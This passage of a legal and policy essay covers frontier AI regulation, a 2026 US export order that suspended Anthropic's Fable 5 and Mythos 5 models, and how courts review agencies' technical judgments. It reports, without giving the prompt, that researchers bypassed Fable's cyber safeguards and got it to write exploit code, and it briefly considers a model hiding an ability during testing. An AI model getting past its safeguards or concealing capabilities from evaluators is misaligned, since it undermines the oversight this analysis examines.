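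The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each covered model, including a detailed justification for why the model's risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to what the DeepMind reviewers wanted from a safety case, whereas California and New York require only a summary of results.

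### Rules that reward following a standard

Legislators often want to encourage companies to follow a standard without making it compulsory. They can create a presumption that a company following the standard has obeyed the law, or a safe harbour, which shields a company from liability if it meets certain conditions.

Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes American examples of both as of March 2026. A Washington State bill on automated decision-making, HB 2157, would presume that a company complied if it followed the general AI risk management standard from either the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or the International Organization for Standardization. A Texas law in force gives companies that follow the NIST standard, or another recognised one, an affirmative defence, which is a form of safe harbour in which the company has to prove that it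 met the conditions.

Under either rule, it matters what the standard requires. The NIST framework tells a company how to organise its work on risk, and a company can follow it carefully without running a good test for biological weapons risk. Proof that a developer followed it is useful evidence of orderly management, but does little to show that a particular model is safe. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would have shielded developers from product liability suits if their testing was "consistent with industry best practices" and they filed a data sheet with the state that included the results of attacks on their own systems. In frontier AI, a handful of developers set those practices, and Stelling and colleagues found that even their best commitments on analysing risk were weak.

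Europe's presumption is narrower. Under the AI Act, a developer can rely on the code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised European standard for these models exists. Once it does, a developer that follows the standard will be presumed to comply, but only with the duties the standard covers. A developer that uses neither must show that its own methods are adequate.

California has been even more cautious. SB 53 treats a developer as having published the required information if it appears in a system card. State officials may also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state one. But following its own framework does not create a presumption under SB 53 that a developer took due care, and the law states that it relieves nobody of duties under other laws, so a victim can still sue.

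Some proposals would have the state approve private verifiers and reward the developers they certify. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate such organisations, and certified developers could have used their certificates as a defence in injury lawsuits. Private verifiers could pay for scarce experts and update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But they would have to compete for developers' business, and the history of bond ratings suggests that some would do so by being lenient, which would make certificates least reliable in the cases where victims needed to challenge them.

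*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a federal agency, funded by public money instead of industry fees, that would accredit several competing evaluators. Public funding would make the agency more independent than SB 813's verifiers, though it would still matter who picked the evaluator for each model. If legislators create a safe harbour, the safest version would cover only the claims a verifier had tested, on the version of the model it had tested, and would lapse if the developer had withheld information.

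### Federal testing by agreement

The federal government has much better access to frontier models than the states do, but its access depends on agreements with the companies. Testing is mainly done by a small centre within NIST, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Rasser counts more than 40 evaluations.

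On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme through which developers could give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before release. He had put off signing an earlier version for nearly two weeks because he feared it would make it harder to compete with China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the programme covered, using tests that might be classified. The order also said that nothing in it authorised a compulsory licence for new models.

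The detailed framework was ready in early August, and the White House reviewed it with the companies but did not publish it. Axios reported in *Scoop* (August 2026) that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but not models that anyone can download. It did not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and one of Axios' sources summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies, "you know what I mean." Fortune found that the thresholds and the list of "trusted partners" who would get early access were also secret. In September there was still no public standard for reporting incidents.

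This causes a practical problem for California. Its officials may accept an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's incident reports, but they would need a rule whose requirements they could compare with the state's.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June that officials had told the testing centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired, and the next resigned after a few months. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two anonymous former officials as saying that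 officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The arrangement might help the centre, which is so small that it has trouble getting attention, because being closer to the president could bring it money and influence. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry. The centre has little legal protection against that because its responsibilities are not set out in statute, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. Nobody has shown that the White House has changed a finding, but a regulator or judge who receives a finding from the centre should ask who saw the draft and what they changed, and should give it less weight if the centre cannot say.

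Another problem is that if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders learn its opinion of a model mainly from the company that made it. A developer's report that government experts liked its safeguards is then one more safety claim that only the government can confirm. This problem soon arose.

### The order that switched off Fable and Mythos

On June 9, 2026, a week after the executive order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

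Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed some of its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

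On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass.

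Anthropic did not deny that the bypass worked, but argued that it was narrow, unlocking one kind of task rather than the wide range of attacks that a "universal" bypass would allow. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic had also designed Fable's safeguards to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and it said the bypass fell within that margin.

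The government's supporters described a much more serious problem. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that a credible partner of both sides had shown a bypass that made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts and concludes that the facts were unclear.

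A tester could have checked much of what was in dispute. If a weaker model already on sale can do the same work, blocking Fable takes little away from an attacker. Someone with Amazon's prompts and a few other models could have quickly repeated Anthropic's comparison and seen whether this bypass gave attackers anything new. That would not have settled everything, because a bypass found within three days of release might mean there were others still to be found. No public document shows that the government made the comparison before it acted.

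Amazon competes with Anthropic, which is a reason to treat its warning with caution. But it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it stood to lose from a shutdown, which makes the warning more credible. These facts don't show how dangerous the bypass was, but they are reasons for the government to have tested the claim instead of choosing which company to trust.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department either overrode its own experts on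 June 12 or acted before they had finished. CAISI had stopped publishing its reviews, so outsiders could not tell which.

The department let some American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the rest of the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Fable returned to the public on July 1. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. The figure covers only that technique, so it is little guide to how well the filter would stop others.

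Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter seen by Reuters. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. These conditions are broad, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic was meeting them.

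### Why Anthropic had little chance in court

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. Kessler testified that they also do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences.

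Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second covers exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found public evidence for such a risk, but no precedent for using this ground to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

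It is also doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. When a user in Canada sends a question to an American server and gets an answer, the model stays on the server. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that giving foreigners the model's weights would probably be a "release" of technology, but that letting them put questions to it probably is not. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power to control remote use, which would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

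In the government's favor, Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's outputs might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build equipment for cyberattacks. The department could also argue that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. The Harvard essay replies that the letter restricted the models, not particular outputs, and that export rules have not treated the mere possibility of copying as a release.

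In most areas of law, Anthropic could have made the simpler argument that the department had failed to consider the evidence that weaker models did the same thing, and the department would have had to answer from its record. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts actions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions on judicial review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds what Congress authorised, though courts make the second argument difficult. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on an export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington required it to show that officials had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and it failed to win a preliminary injunction.

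A court reviewing the Fable order could therefore have considered whether access is an export, though under a test that favoured the government. It would have had little chance to consider what mattered most to the public, whether the bypass was dangerous. The department did not need to persuade anyone that its technical judgment was reasonable, so it had less reason to put that judgment in writing.

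One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the order, arguing that no statute authorized it. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case once Anthropic's models were available again. The legal questions are still open, and the department can send another letter at any time.

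### How much speed and secrecy the danger justified

There is a serious case for moving fast. If a bypass turns a public model into a tool for cyberattacks, every day of delay gives attackers time to find and use it. Writing a regulation takes months, and even a fast lawsuit takes weeks. A temporary shutdown is also easier to undo than a successful attack on a power grid. The developer loses money whenever its model is off, so it has a reason to see a bypass as minor. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the legal argument that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model is just the sort of product they exist for.

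The same concern explains some of the secrecy. People could have learned how to use the bypass from a public order that described it. Developers also have a harder time training their models to pass classified tests, and agencies may not want foreign governments to know which abilities worry them most.

Opponents deny that the order made anyone safer. Fable and Mythos were also helping people find and repair flaws in their own systems, and the shutdown ended that help. The R Street Institute argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, so a government that treats each one as an emergency could switch off any model at any time. Anthropic similarly argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. That claim goes a bit far, since the government could have applied the standard only to models with unusual cyber abilities, but it never said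 what the standard was.

The lack of a stated reason also made the order look personal. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from its contracts earlier in the year, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. The suspicion may be unfair, but a government that gives no reasons has no good way to rebut it, and other companies will decide for themselves whether it is true.

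OpenAI seems to have done so. On June 26 it limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government asked it to, and it got approval for a wide release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary programme had by then become compulsory in practice. Kessler's testimony supports that reading. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not.

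These arguments for speed are much better than the arguments for secrecy. An official who receives a credible warning on a Friday afternoon may have to act before anyone can test it. That justifies a short order, but the reason for keeping it in force weakens as evidence comes in. By the second week, the government had time to repeat Anthropic's comparison and record the result. It could have published its conclusion and its standard for a dangerous bypass while keeping the prompts secret. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, made the same point about the August framework, saying that the country should not have to choose between security and transparency (Mitchell, 2026, in *SCOOP*).

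Rasser's proposal would build that distinction into law. The agency he proposes could conduct a 72-hour emergency review of a specific claim and then impose a temporary restriction. The restriction would lapse unless the agency obtained independent validation and issued a written decision within 30 days, and a court could review the decision. A narrow bypass might lead only to a patch and closer monitoring. Three days may be enough to check one reported bypass if the agency tested the model before release, but it is very little time to study a model from scratch.

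His proposal would need money as well as a statute. He says CAISI has roughly 30 staff and cites an estimate that properly equipping it would cost about $84 million a year, more than eight times its current funding. Without more staff, an agency with a 72-hour deadline would probably have to choose between two companies' accounts of the same model, as the government appears to have done in June.

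## How courts review an agency's technical judgment

Export-control law shielded the Fable order from most judicial review. But if Congress set up a regulator that could block AI models, people could normally challenge its decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). In the bioweapon example, the public-health group suing over the regulator's approval could argue that the regulator misread the statute, that it lacked evidence, or that it ignored an expert who disagreed. Judges apply a different test to each argument.

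### What the statute means

In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a Texas meatpacking plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent on call as firefighters. The federal official who administered the wage law thought most of those hours should count as work, but not time spent eating and sleeping. The Supreme Court said his opinion did not bind judges, but he had more experience with such questions than they did. The weight of his opinion depended on how thoroughly he had considered the matter, how sound his reasoning was, how consistent he had been, and anything else that made it persuasive.

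Forty years later, the Court told judges to defer more. In *Chevron* (1984), it let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treat a whole factory as one source of pollution. Under the ruling, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if another reading was better. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) lists three assumptions behind this rule: that Congress had meant the agency to settle the ambiguity, that the agency understood the statute better than a court would, and that it was more accountable to voters.

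The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, so a judge now looks for the best reading of the statute and, under *Skidmore*, gives the agency's view only as much weight as its persuasiveness warrants. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, studied decisions that cited the case in the first six months after the ruling. Lower federal courts struck down almost 84 per cent of the new agency rules they reviewed, but upheld more than 60 per cent of other agency actions, such as orders in individual cases. Craig thinks courts would have struck down many of the rules even without *Loper Bright*. Still, an AI regulator's decision to approve or refuse one model may be more likely to survive review than a rule covering all models.

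*Loper Bright* left agencies with more freedom than these figures suggest. Congress can still give an agency the job of defining a term, and it needs no special wording to do so, as Sohoni points out in *Chevron's Legacy*. The judge then checks only that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned properly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given a state agency this kind of power. From 2027, the agency could have set the amount of computation that brought a model under the law, while the statute itself fixed a minimum training cost of $100 million (*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, Institute for Law & AI).

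Congress could do the same with the phrase "materially assists" in the bioweapon example by defining it as a gain in ability above a level the regulator chooses. If the regulator then set the threshold at ten points and explained why, a judge who preferred five could not substitute that number.

It is less clear who decides how a statutory term applies to particular facts. In another case from 1944, the Supreme Court let the National Labor Relations Board decide whether newspaper sellers counted as "employees". According to the Congressional Research Service, the *Loper Bright* majority did not reject that decision and described it as one where applying the term was closely tied to finding the facts. Whether a four-point gap "materially" assists a weapon-maker looks like a similar question. Desai argues in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence* that the Court left such questions open, which is one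 reason he expects *Loper Bright* to change much less than its supporters hope or its critics fear.

A regulator would have more trouble licensing AI models under an old statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to exercise a power of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that judges would apply this rule to a licensing scheme for AI, an industry that drew more than $100 billion of private investment in 2024. They conclude that no existing agency could run such a scheme without a new law. Even under a new law, a regulator with the power to block releases could not assume that it could also stop a training run.

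### Whether the evidence is good enough

A court usually asks whether "substantial evidence" supports an agency's findings of fact. Despite its name, this standard requires only as much evidence as a reasonable person might accept as adequate.

*Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) shows how low that standard can be. A job-market expert testified that there were many jobs a former construction worker seeking disability benefits could still do. She had relied partly on her own surveys, which she refused to hand over because they contained confidential information about her clients. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that her testimony could still count as substantial evidence, although judges could find in a particular case that such a refusal made the evidence too weak. Likewise, the bioweapon approval would not automatically fail just because the developer had withheld its test problems.

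Judges give agencies even more leeway over predictions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, although nobody had yet built a permanent storage site. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), saying that judges must generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise and at the frontiers of science. The Court also noted that the Commission had been open about the uncertainty and had probably overestimated other risks to compensate.

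This extreme version of deference seemed to be fading. Hammond found in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* (2024) that the Supreme Court had not relied on it since 1989. Lower courts still quoted the phrase, but most then went through the challenger's objections one by one, as in any other case.

The Court revived it a year later in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after preparing an environmental study of about 3,600 pages. An appeals court thought the study should have examined more fully the extra drilling and refining the railway would lead to. All eight justices who took part sided with the board, and the majority repeated that judges should be at their most deferential towards an agency's scientific predictions. The case concerned a law that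 requires agencies to study environmental harm but not to prevent it, so judges may defer less under a law that forbids dangerous products.

Judges might defer less to an AI regulator's forecasts than to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), because they may doubt that the AI regulator has any special expertise. The NRC had its own nuclear engineers and years of experience with reactors, while the federal centre that tests AI models has only a small staff. A challenger could reasonably argue that courts should defer only to agencies that have the relevant expertise.

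### Whether the agency gave good reasons

An agency with enough evidence can still lose if it does not explain how the evidence led to its decision. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Federal officials had scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. They reasoned that nearly all manufacturers would choose detachable belts and that people would detach them. The Supreme Court found that the officials had never considered requiring airbags instead.

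Under *State Farm*, an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion. Lawyers call this hard-look review, although the judge mainly checks whether the agency itself took a hard look.

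The Court applied the test strictly in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The EPA had adopted a plan to limit ozone pollution that drifts across state borders, assuming that 23 states would follow it. Court orders in other cases then removed about half of those states from the plan, at least temporarily. The justices voted five to four to suspend the plan because the EPA had not properly answered people who asked whether the same limits would make sense with fewer states. Justice Barrett wrote in dissent that hardly anyone had raised this point with the agency, and that the EPA's method did not seem to depend on the number of states.

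A year later, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the justices were unanimously more lenient. Two companies that made flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes said the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had misled them about the studies they would need and then refused their applications for lack of evidence. The Court found the refusals consistent enough with the FDA's earlier guidance, which had not committed the agency to accepting any particular kind of study. It sent back only a narrower issue about marketing plans that the FDA had called important but had not read.

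This decision would help an AI regulator, which can hardly know which tests will still work on next year's models. The regulator could refuse a weak application without having specified the exact test it wanted, as long as it had not promised to accept weaker evidence.

These cases conflict less than they appear to. Courts often uphold an agency's scientific judgment even when other experts think it is wrong, but the agency runs a serious risk of losing if it doesn't answer an important objection.

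### The bioweapon approval in court

The group's strongest argument may be that the regulator misread the statute. Suppose the regulator read "materially assists" as covering only help that a beginner could use. If the judge thinks the words also cover help for a trained biologist, the judge will probably overturn the approval, because none of the volunteers was trained in biology and the regulator would have no evidence about people who are. The regulator could better defend its reading if it had published it earlier, applied it to other developers' models, and supported it with research on who tries to make such weapons. If it first adopted the reading to approve this model, a judge would have little reason to give that reading weight.

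It would be harder for the group to win by arguing that the regulator lacked evidence. The test may have been too small to rule out a gap above ten points, but the best estimate is still four, and a reasonable person might accept that as evidence of a gap below ten. The group would do better to argue that the regulator overlooked the uncertainty. The NRC won *Baltimore Gas* partly because it had discussed how little anyone knew. A decision that reported only "four points" would suggest that the regulator had not noticed the problem.

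The burden of proof could decide this part of the case. A test that cannot rule out a larger gap is a serious weakness if the statute allows a release only when the developer shows the model is safe, but it supports the approval if the regulator must allow the release unless it can prove danger. Deference would also have protected the regulator if it had blocked the model, so it does not necessarily help developers.

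Suppose a biosecurity researcher had sent the regulator a study in which the model raised trained biologists' scores by 15 points, and the regulator's decision had not mentioned it. Under *State Farm* and *Ohio v. EPA*, that omission would be a serious mistake. But the regulator would not have had to agree with the researcher. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), opponents of a dam produced new evidence that it would harm fish. The Army Corps of Engineers had considered the evidence and explained why it disagreed. Hammond describes how the Supreme Court examined the studies before upholding the Corps. An agency may rely on its own qualified experts, even if a judge finds the other side's more convincing. A court might therefore have upheld the approval if the regulator had spent a few pages explaining why the 15-point study was unreliable.

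A successful court challenge would not necessarily take the model off the market. A judge who finds the regulator's reasoning inadequate normally sends the decision back, and the regulator may reach the same result with better reasons. Judges sometimes leave the original decision in force in the meantime. A year's delay can still leave time to prevent most of the harm from a drug or a dam, but by then millions of people may have used an AI model, and its developer may have replaced it.

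### When the agency copies the company's analysis

Judges give agencies leeway because they expect agencies to use their own judgment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up a $650 million telephone subsidy, taking the figure from a coalition of phone companies. In *Texas Office of Public Utility Counsel v. FCC* (2001), a federal appeals court sent the figure back to the FCC. It held that an agency fails to act as a rational decision-maker if it defers almost completely to private parties' estimates, even when all the parties agree on them.

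Courts have developed this principle furthest in environmental law. In *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1972), the commission had not prepared its own environmental statement for a proposed power line and had used the applicant's instead. The appeals court ruled that the commission had abdicated part of its responsibility and warned that an applicant's statement was likely to rest on self-serving assumptions.

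The same problem can arise when an agency writes the document itself. In *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), an Illinois town wanted to build a reservoir to supply itself and a neighbouring water district. The Corps accepted that a single source had to serve both, so it never studied whether two sources would do less damage. The appeals court told the Corps to be more sceptical of claims from the party that stood to gain most. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by checking a developer's calculations but accepting without question that beginners were the right people to test.

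An agency can still use an applicant's data, as the FDA does when it reviews new drugs. In 2023 Congress let project sponsors write environmental impact statements under an agency's supervision, but it required the agency to evaluate each statement independently and take responsibility for its contents.

To meet that standard in the bioweapon case, the regulator would need to have evidence of its own work in the record. This might include a statistician's memo recalculating the scores, the questions staff sent to the developer, and the regulator's own reasons for accepting a ten-point threshold. Without any such evidence, the group could argue that the regulator had adopted the company's report without checking it. The group would still have to overcome the presumption that officials do their jobs properly, and a decision is not unlawful merely because it borrows some of the developer's wording.

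Courts may also give an agency less deference when it relies on someone else's expertise. Hammond cites a 2017 case in which the Bureau of Land Management had relied on other federal agencies for an economic analysis, and the judges declined to give it extra deference because the expertise was not its own. A regulator that relied on the expertise of the company it regulates would have an even weaker claim to deference.

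The duty of independent evaluation is clearest in environmental cases because Congress and regulators wrote it into the rules there. Under other statutes, a challenger has to rely on the agency's general duty to give reasons, and judges differ on how much that duty requires. Congress could remove the doubt by putting the 2023 wording into any statute that creates an AI regulator.

### How much a private body can decide

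The Constitution limits how much government power Congress could give to private certifiers of AI models. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the whole industry, partly because companies would be regulating their competitors. Four years later, it upheld a new coal law that let producers propose minimum prices but left the decision to a public commission.

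An agency's supervision of a private body can be light. The FCC uses a private company to estimate the cost of its telephone subsidies, and the company's figures take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) because the FCC kept control of the final decision. In 2022, a federal appeals court rejected a law that let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, because the government agency overseeing it could not change them. Congress soon gave the agency that power.

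An AI regulator could therefore use private verifiers if it had the power to reject their certificates. This would probably be constitutional even if the regulator rarely used that power. But a regulator that accepted a certificate without reading it could still lose an APA challenge to that decision, because it would have no reasons of its own to give.

### Whether expertise justifies deference

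Hammond and the lawyers Jack Fitzhenry and GianCarlo Canaparo, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, disagree about how much judges should trust agencies' knowledge. Hammond argues that an agency's expertise is more than a few specialists' opinions, because staff from different fields compare their findings and challenge each other under professional standards that a judge working alone cannot reproduce. She adds that a court damages its own credibility when it gets the science wrong. Her example is *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), in which the Supreme Court limited federal protection mainly to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to other waters. She calls this limit hydrologically absurd because it ignores groundwater.

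Hammond thinks the deference in *Baltimore Gas* is too extreme, and that judges should ask, for example, why the agency believed one study over another. She cites research on decades of lawsuits over air-quality standards, which found that pressure from judges could make the EPA's scientific work more rigorous. The EPA's improved methods then gave judges a better standard for reviewing its work.

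Fitzhenry and Canaparo (2025) argue in *Judicial Humility and Reticence in Administrative Law* that judges can learn much of what an agency knows. They borrow a test from the lawyer Paul Ray, under which deference to expertise makes sense only if four conditions are met: the agency has the expertise, it needs the expertise to decide well, it uses the expertise, and the court lacks it and cannot reasonably acquire it. Courts often check the first three conditions but, in their view, rarely ask whether they could learn the subject themselves. Agency scientists have to explain their work to political appointees with no scientific training, so they could explain it to judges too. Fitzhenry and Canaparo also worry that agencies pass off political choices as technical ones.

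The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Fitzhenry and Canaparo do not want judges to replace an agency's purely factual findings, and Hammond wants agencies to explain themselves. They disagree mainly about decisions that mix facts with values, such as the ten-point threshold. Fitzhenry and Canaparo have the better argument about the bioweapon report's statistics, because a judge could learn to follow them in an afternoon. Hammond's argument is stronger for questions such as whether the testers brought out the model's full capabilities, because answering them requires experience with many models and tests.

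Neither argument helps much when nobody knows the answer. A regulator may be unable to tell whether a model has hidden an ability during testing, and then it cannot explain the answer to a judge. Hammond discusses a similar case, *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023). The agency did not know how many endangered whales lobster fishing was killing, so it made cautious assumptions that favoured the whales. An appeals court rejected this approach, partly because the statute did not direct the agency to err on the side of the species. Hammond thinks the court was badly wrong, because Congress normally trusts agencies to draw a line when data are missing.

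If other courts follow that decision, a regulator might lose in court after blocking a model because tests could not rule out a danger. So legislators who want caution should say in the statute what the regulator must do when the evidence is inconclusive.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changes

The argument from expertise also depends on who controls the experts. In March 2025, President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices held this limit unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that freedom from presidential oversight does not create "a promised land of technocratic governance", but often just makes an agency more subservient to Congress.

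Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had wanted decisions on matters such as nuclear energy and chemical hazards to depend on expertise as well as on who was in office. She listed the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court upheld the Federal Reserve's protections on the same day and left open what happens to lower-ranking officials and civil servants. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the law professor Gillian Metzger, who called the language on removal power "extraordinarily broad", and reports that the ruling could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees.

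The decision did not change the tests that judges apply. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural laws like the APA. Courts had also long deferred to agencies whose heads the president could dismiss, including the EPA in *Chevron*. The centre that tests AI models is part of the Commerce Department, so it was not independent of the president before the decision either.

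But *Slaughter* affects which reasons for deference are convincing. Presidential control makes an agency more accountable to voters, which is a reason to let it decide how much risk the public should bear, and so to defer to the ten-point threshold. Presidential control doesn't give a judge any reason to believe that the volunteers' scores were 30 and 26 per cent, and it slightly strengthens the case for asking whether anyone told the staff what to find.

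Judges can act on that suspicion, though they seldom do. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the commerce secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was a pretext. Challengers rarely get enough internal documents to prove pretext. If an agency's scientists wrote and signed their analysis before its political leaders decided, a judge could more easily tell whether the leaders had followed or overruled them.

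Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, wants the Court to go further and limit how much lawmaking power Congress can give to agencies now that the president controls them. If other justices join him, it will be riskier for Congress to let an AI regulator choose a safety threshold.

### State, European and British courts

Most American AI safety law is state law, and *Loper Bright* does not govern how state courts review their own agencies. Craig found that state courts reacted to the decision very differently. Hawaii's Supreme Court strongly condemned it, while courts in states that had never deferred to agencies' readings of statutes, or had stopped doing so, mostly approved.

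California, New York and Illinois, the three states with the leading AI safety laws, review agency decisions differently. California courts give more weight to an agency's reading of the law the more expertise the agency has and the more likely the reading is to be right, much as courts do under *Skidmore*. New York courts ask whether an agency's decision had a rational basis, and they often defer to the agency on technical terms but not on the meaning of plain words. Illinois courts overturn an agency's application of the law to the facts if they find it clearly erroneous.

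Deference will matter less in California, where the Attorney General has to sue a developer to collect a penalty under SB 53. The court will decide the facts itself unless another agency has already ruled on the matter. In New York, the new office that oversees developers may make decisions that judges then review.

State constitutions can also restrict private certifiers. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a scheme that let a private foundation of cotton growers tax other growers to pay for killing insect pests. Among other factors, the court considered whether the foundation had a financial interest that conflicted with its public role. The same question would clearly arise for an AI verifier paid by developers.

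European Union courts largely defer to the European Commission on complex technical questions and generally intervene only if it has made a "manifest error". But in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must still check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it is complete enough, and whether it supports the conclusion. Under the AI Act, the Court has full power to cancel, reduce or increase a fine on the developer of a general-purpose model.

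European courts also require an authority that rejects its scientific committee's opinion to give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. The court set this rule in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), when it upheld the European Union's ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although the Union's scientific committee had not found an immediate risk to people. Under this rule, if a regulator's own scientific advisers had endorsed the 15-point study in the bioweapon example, the regulator could not dismiss it in a sentence or two.

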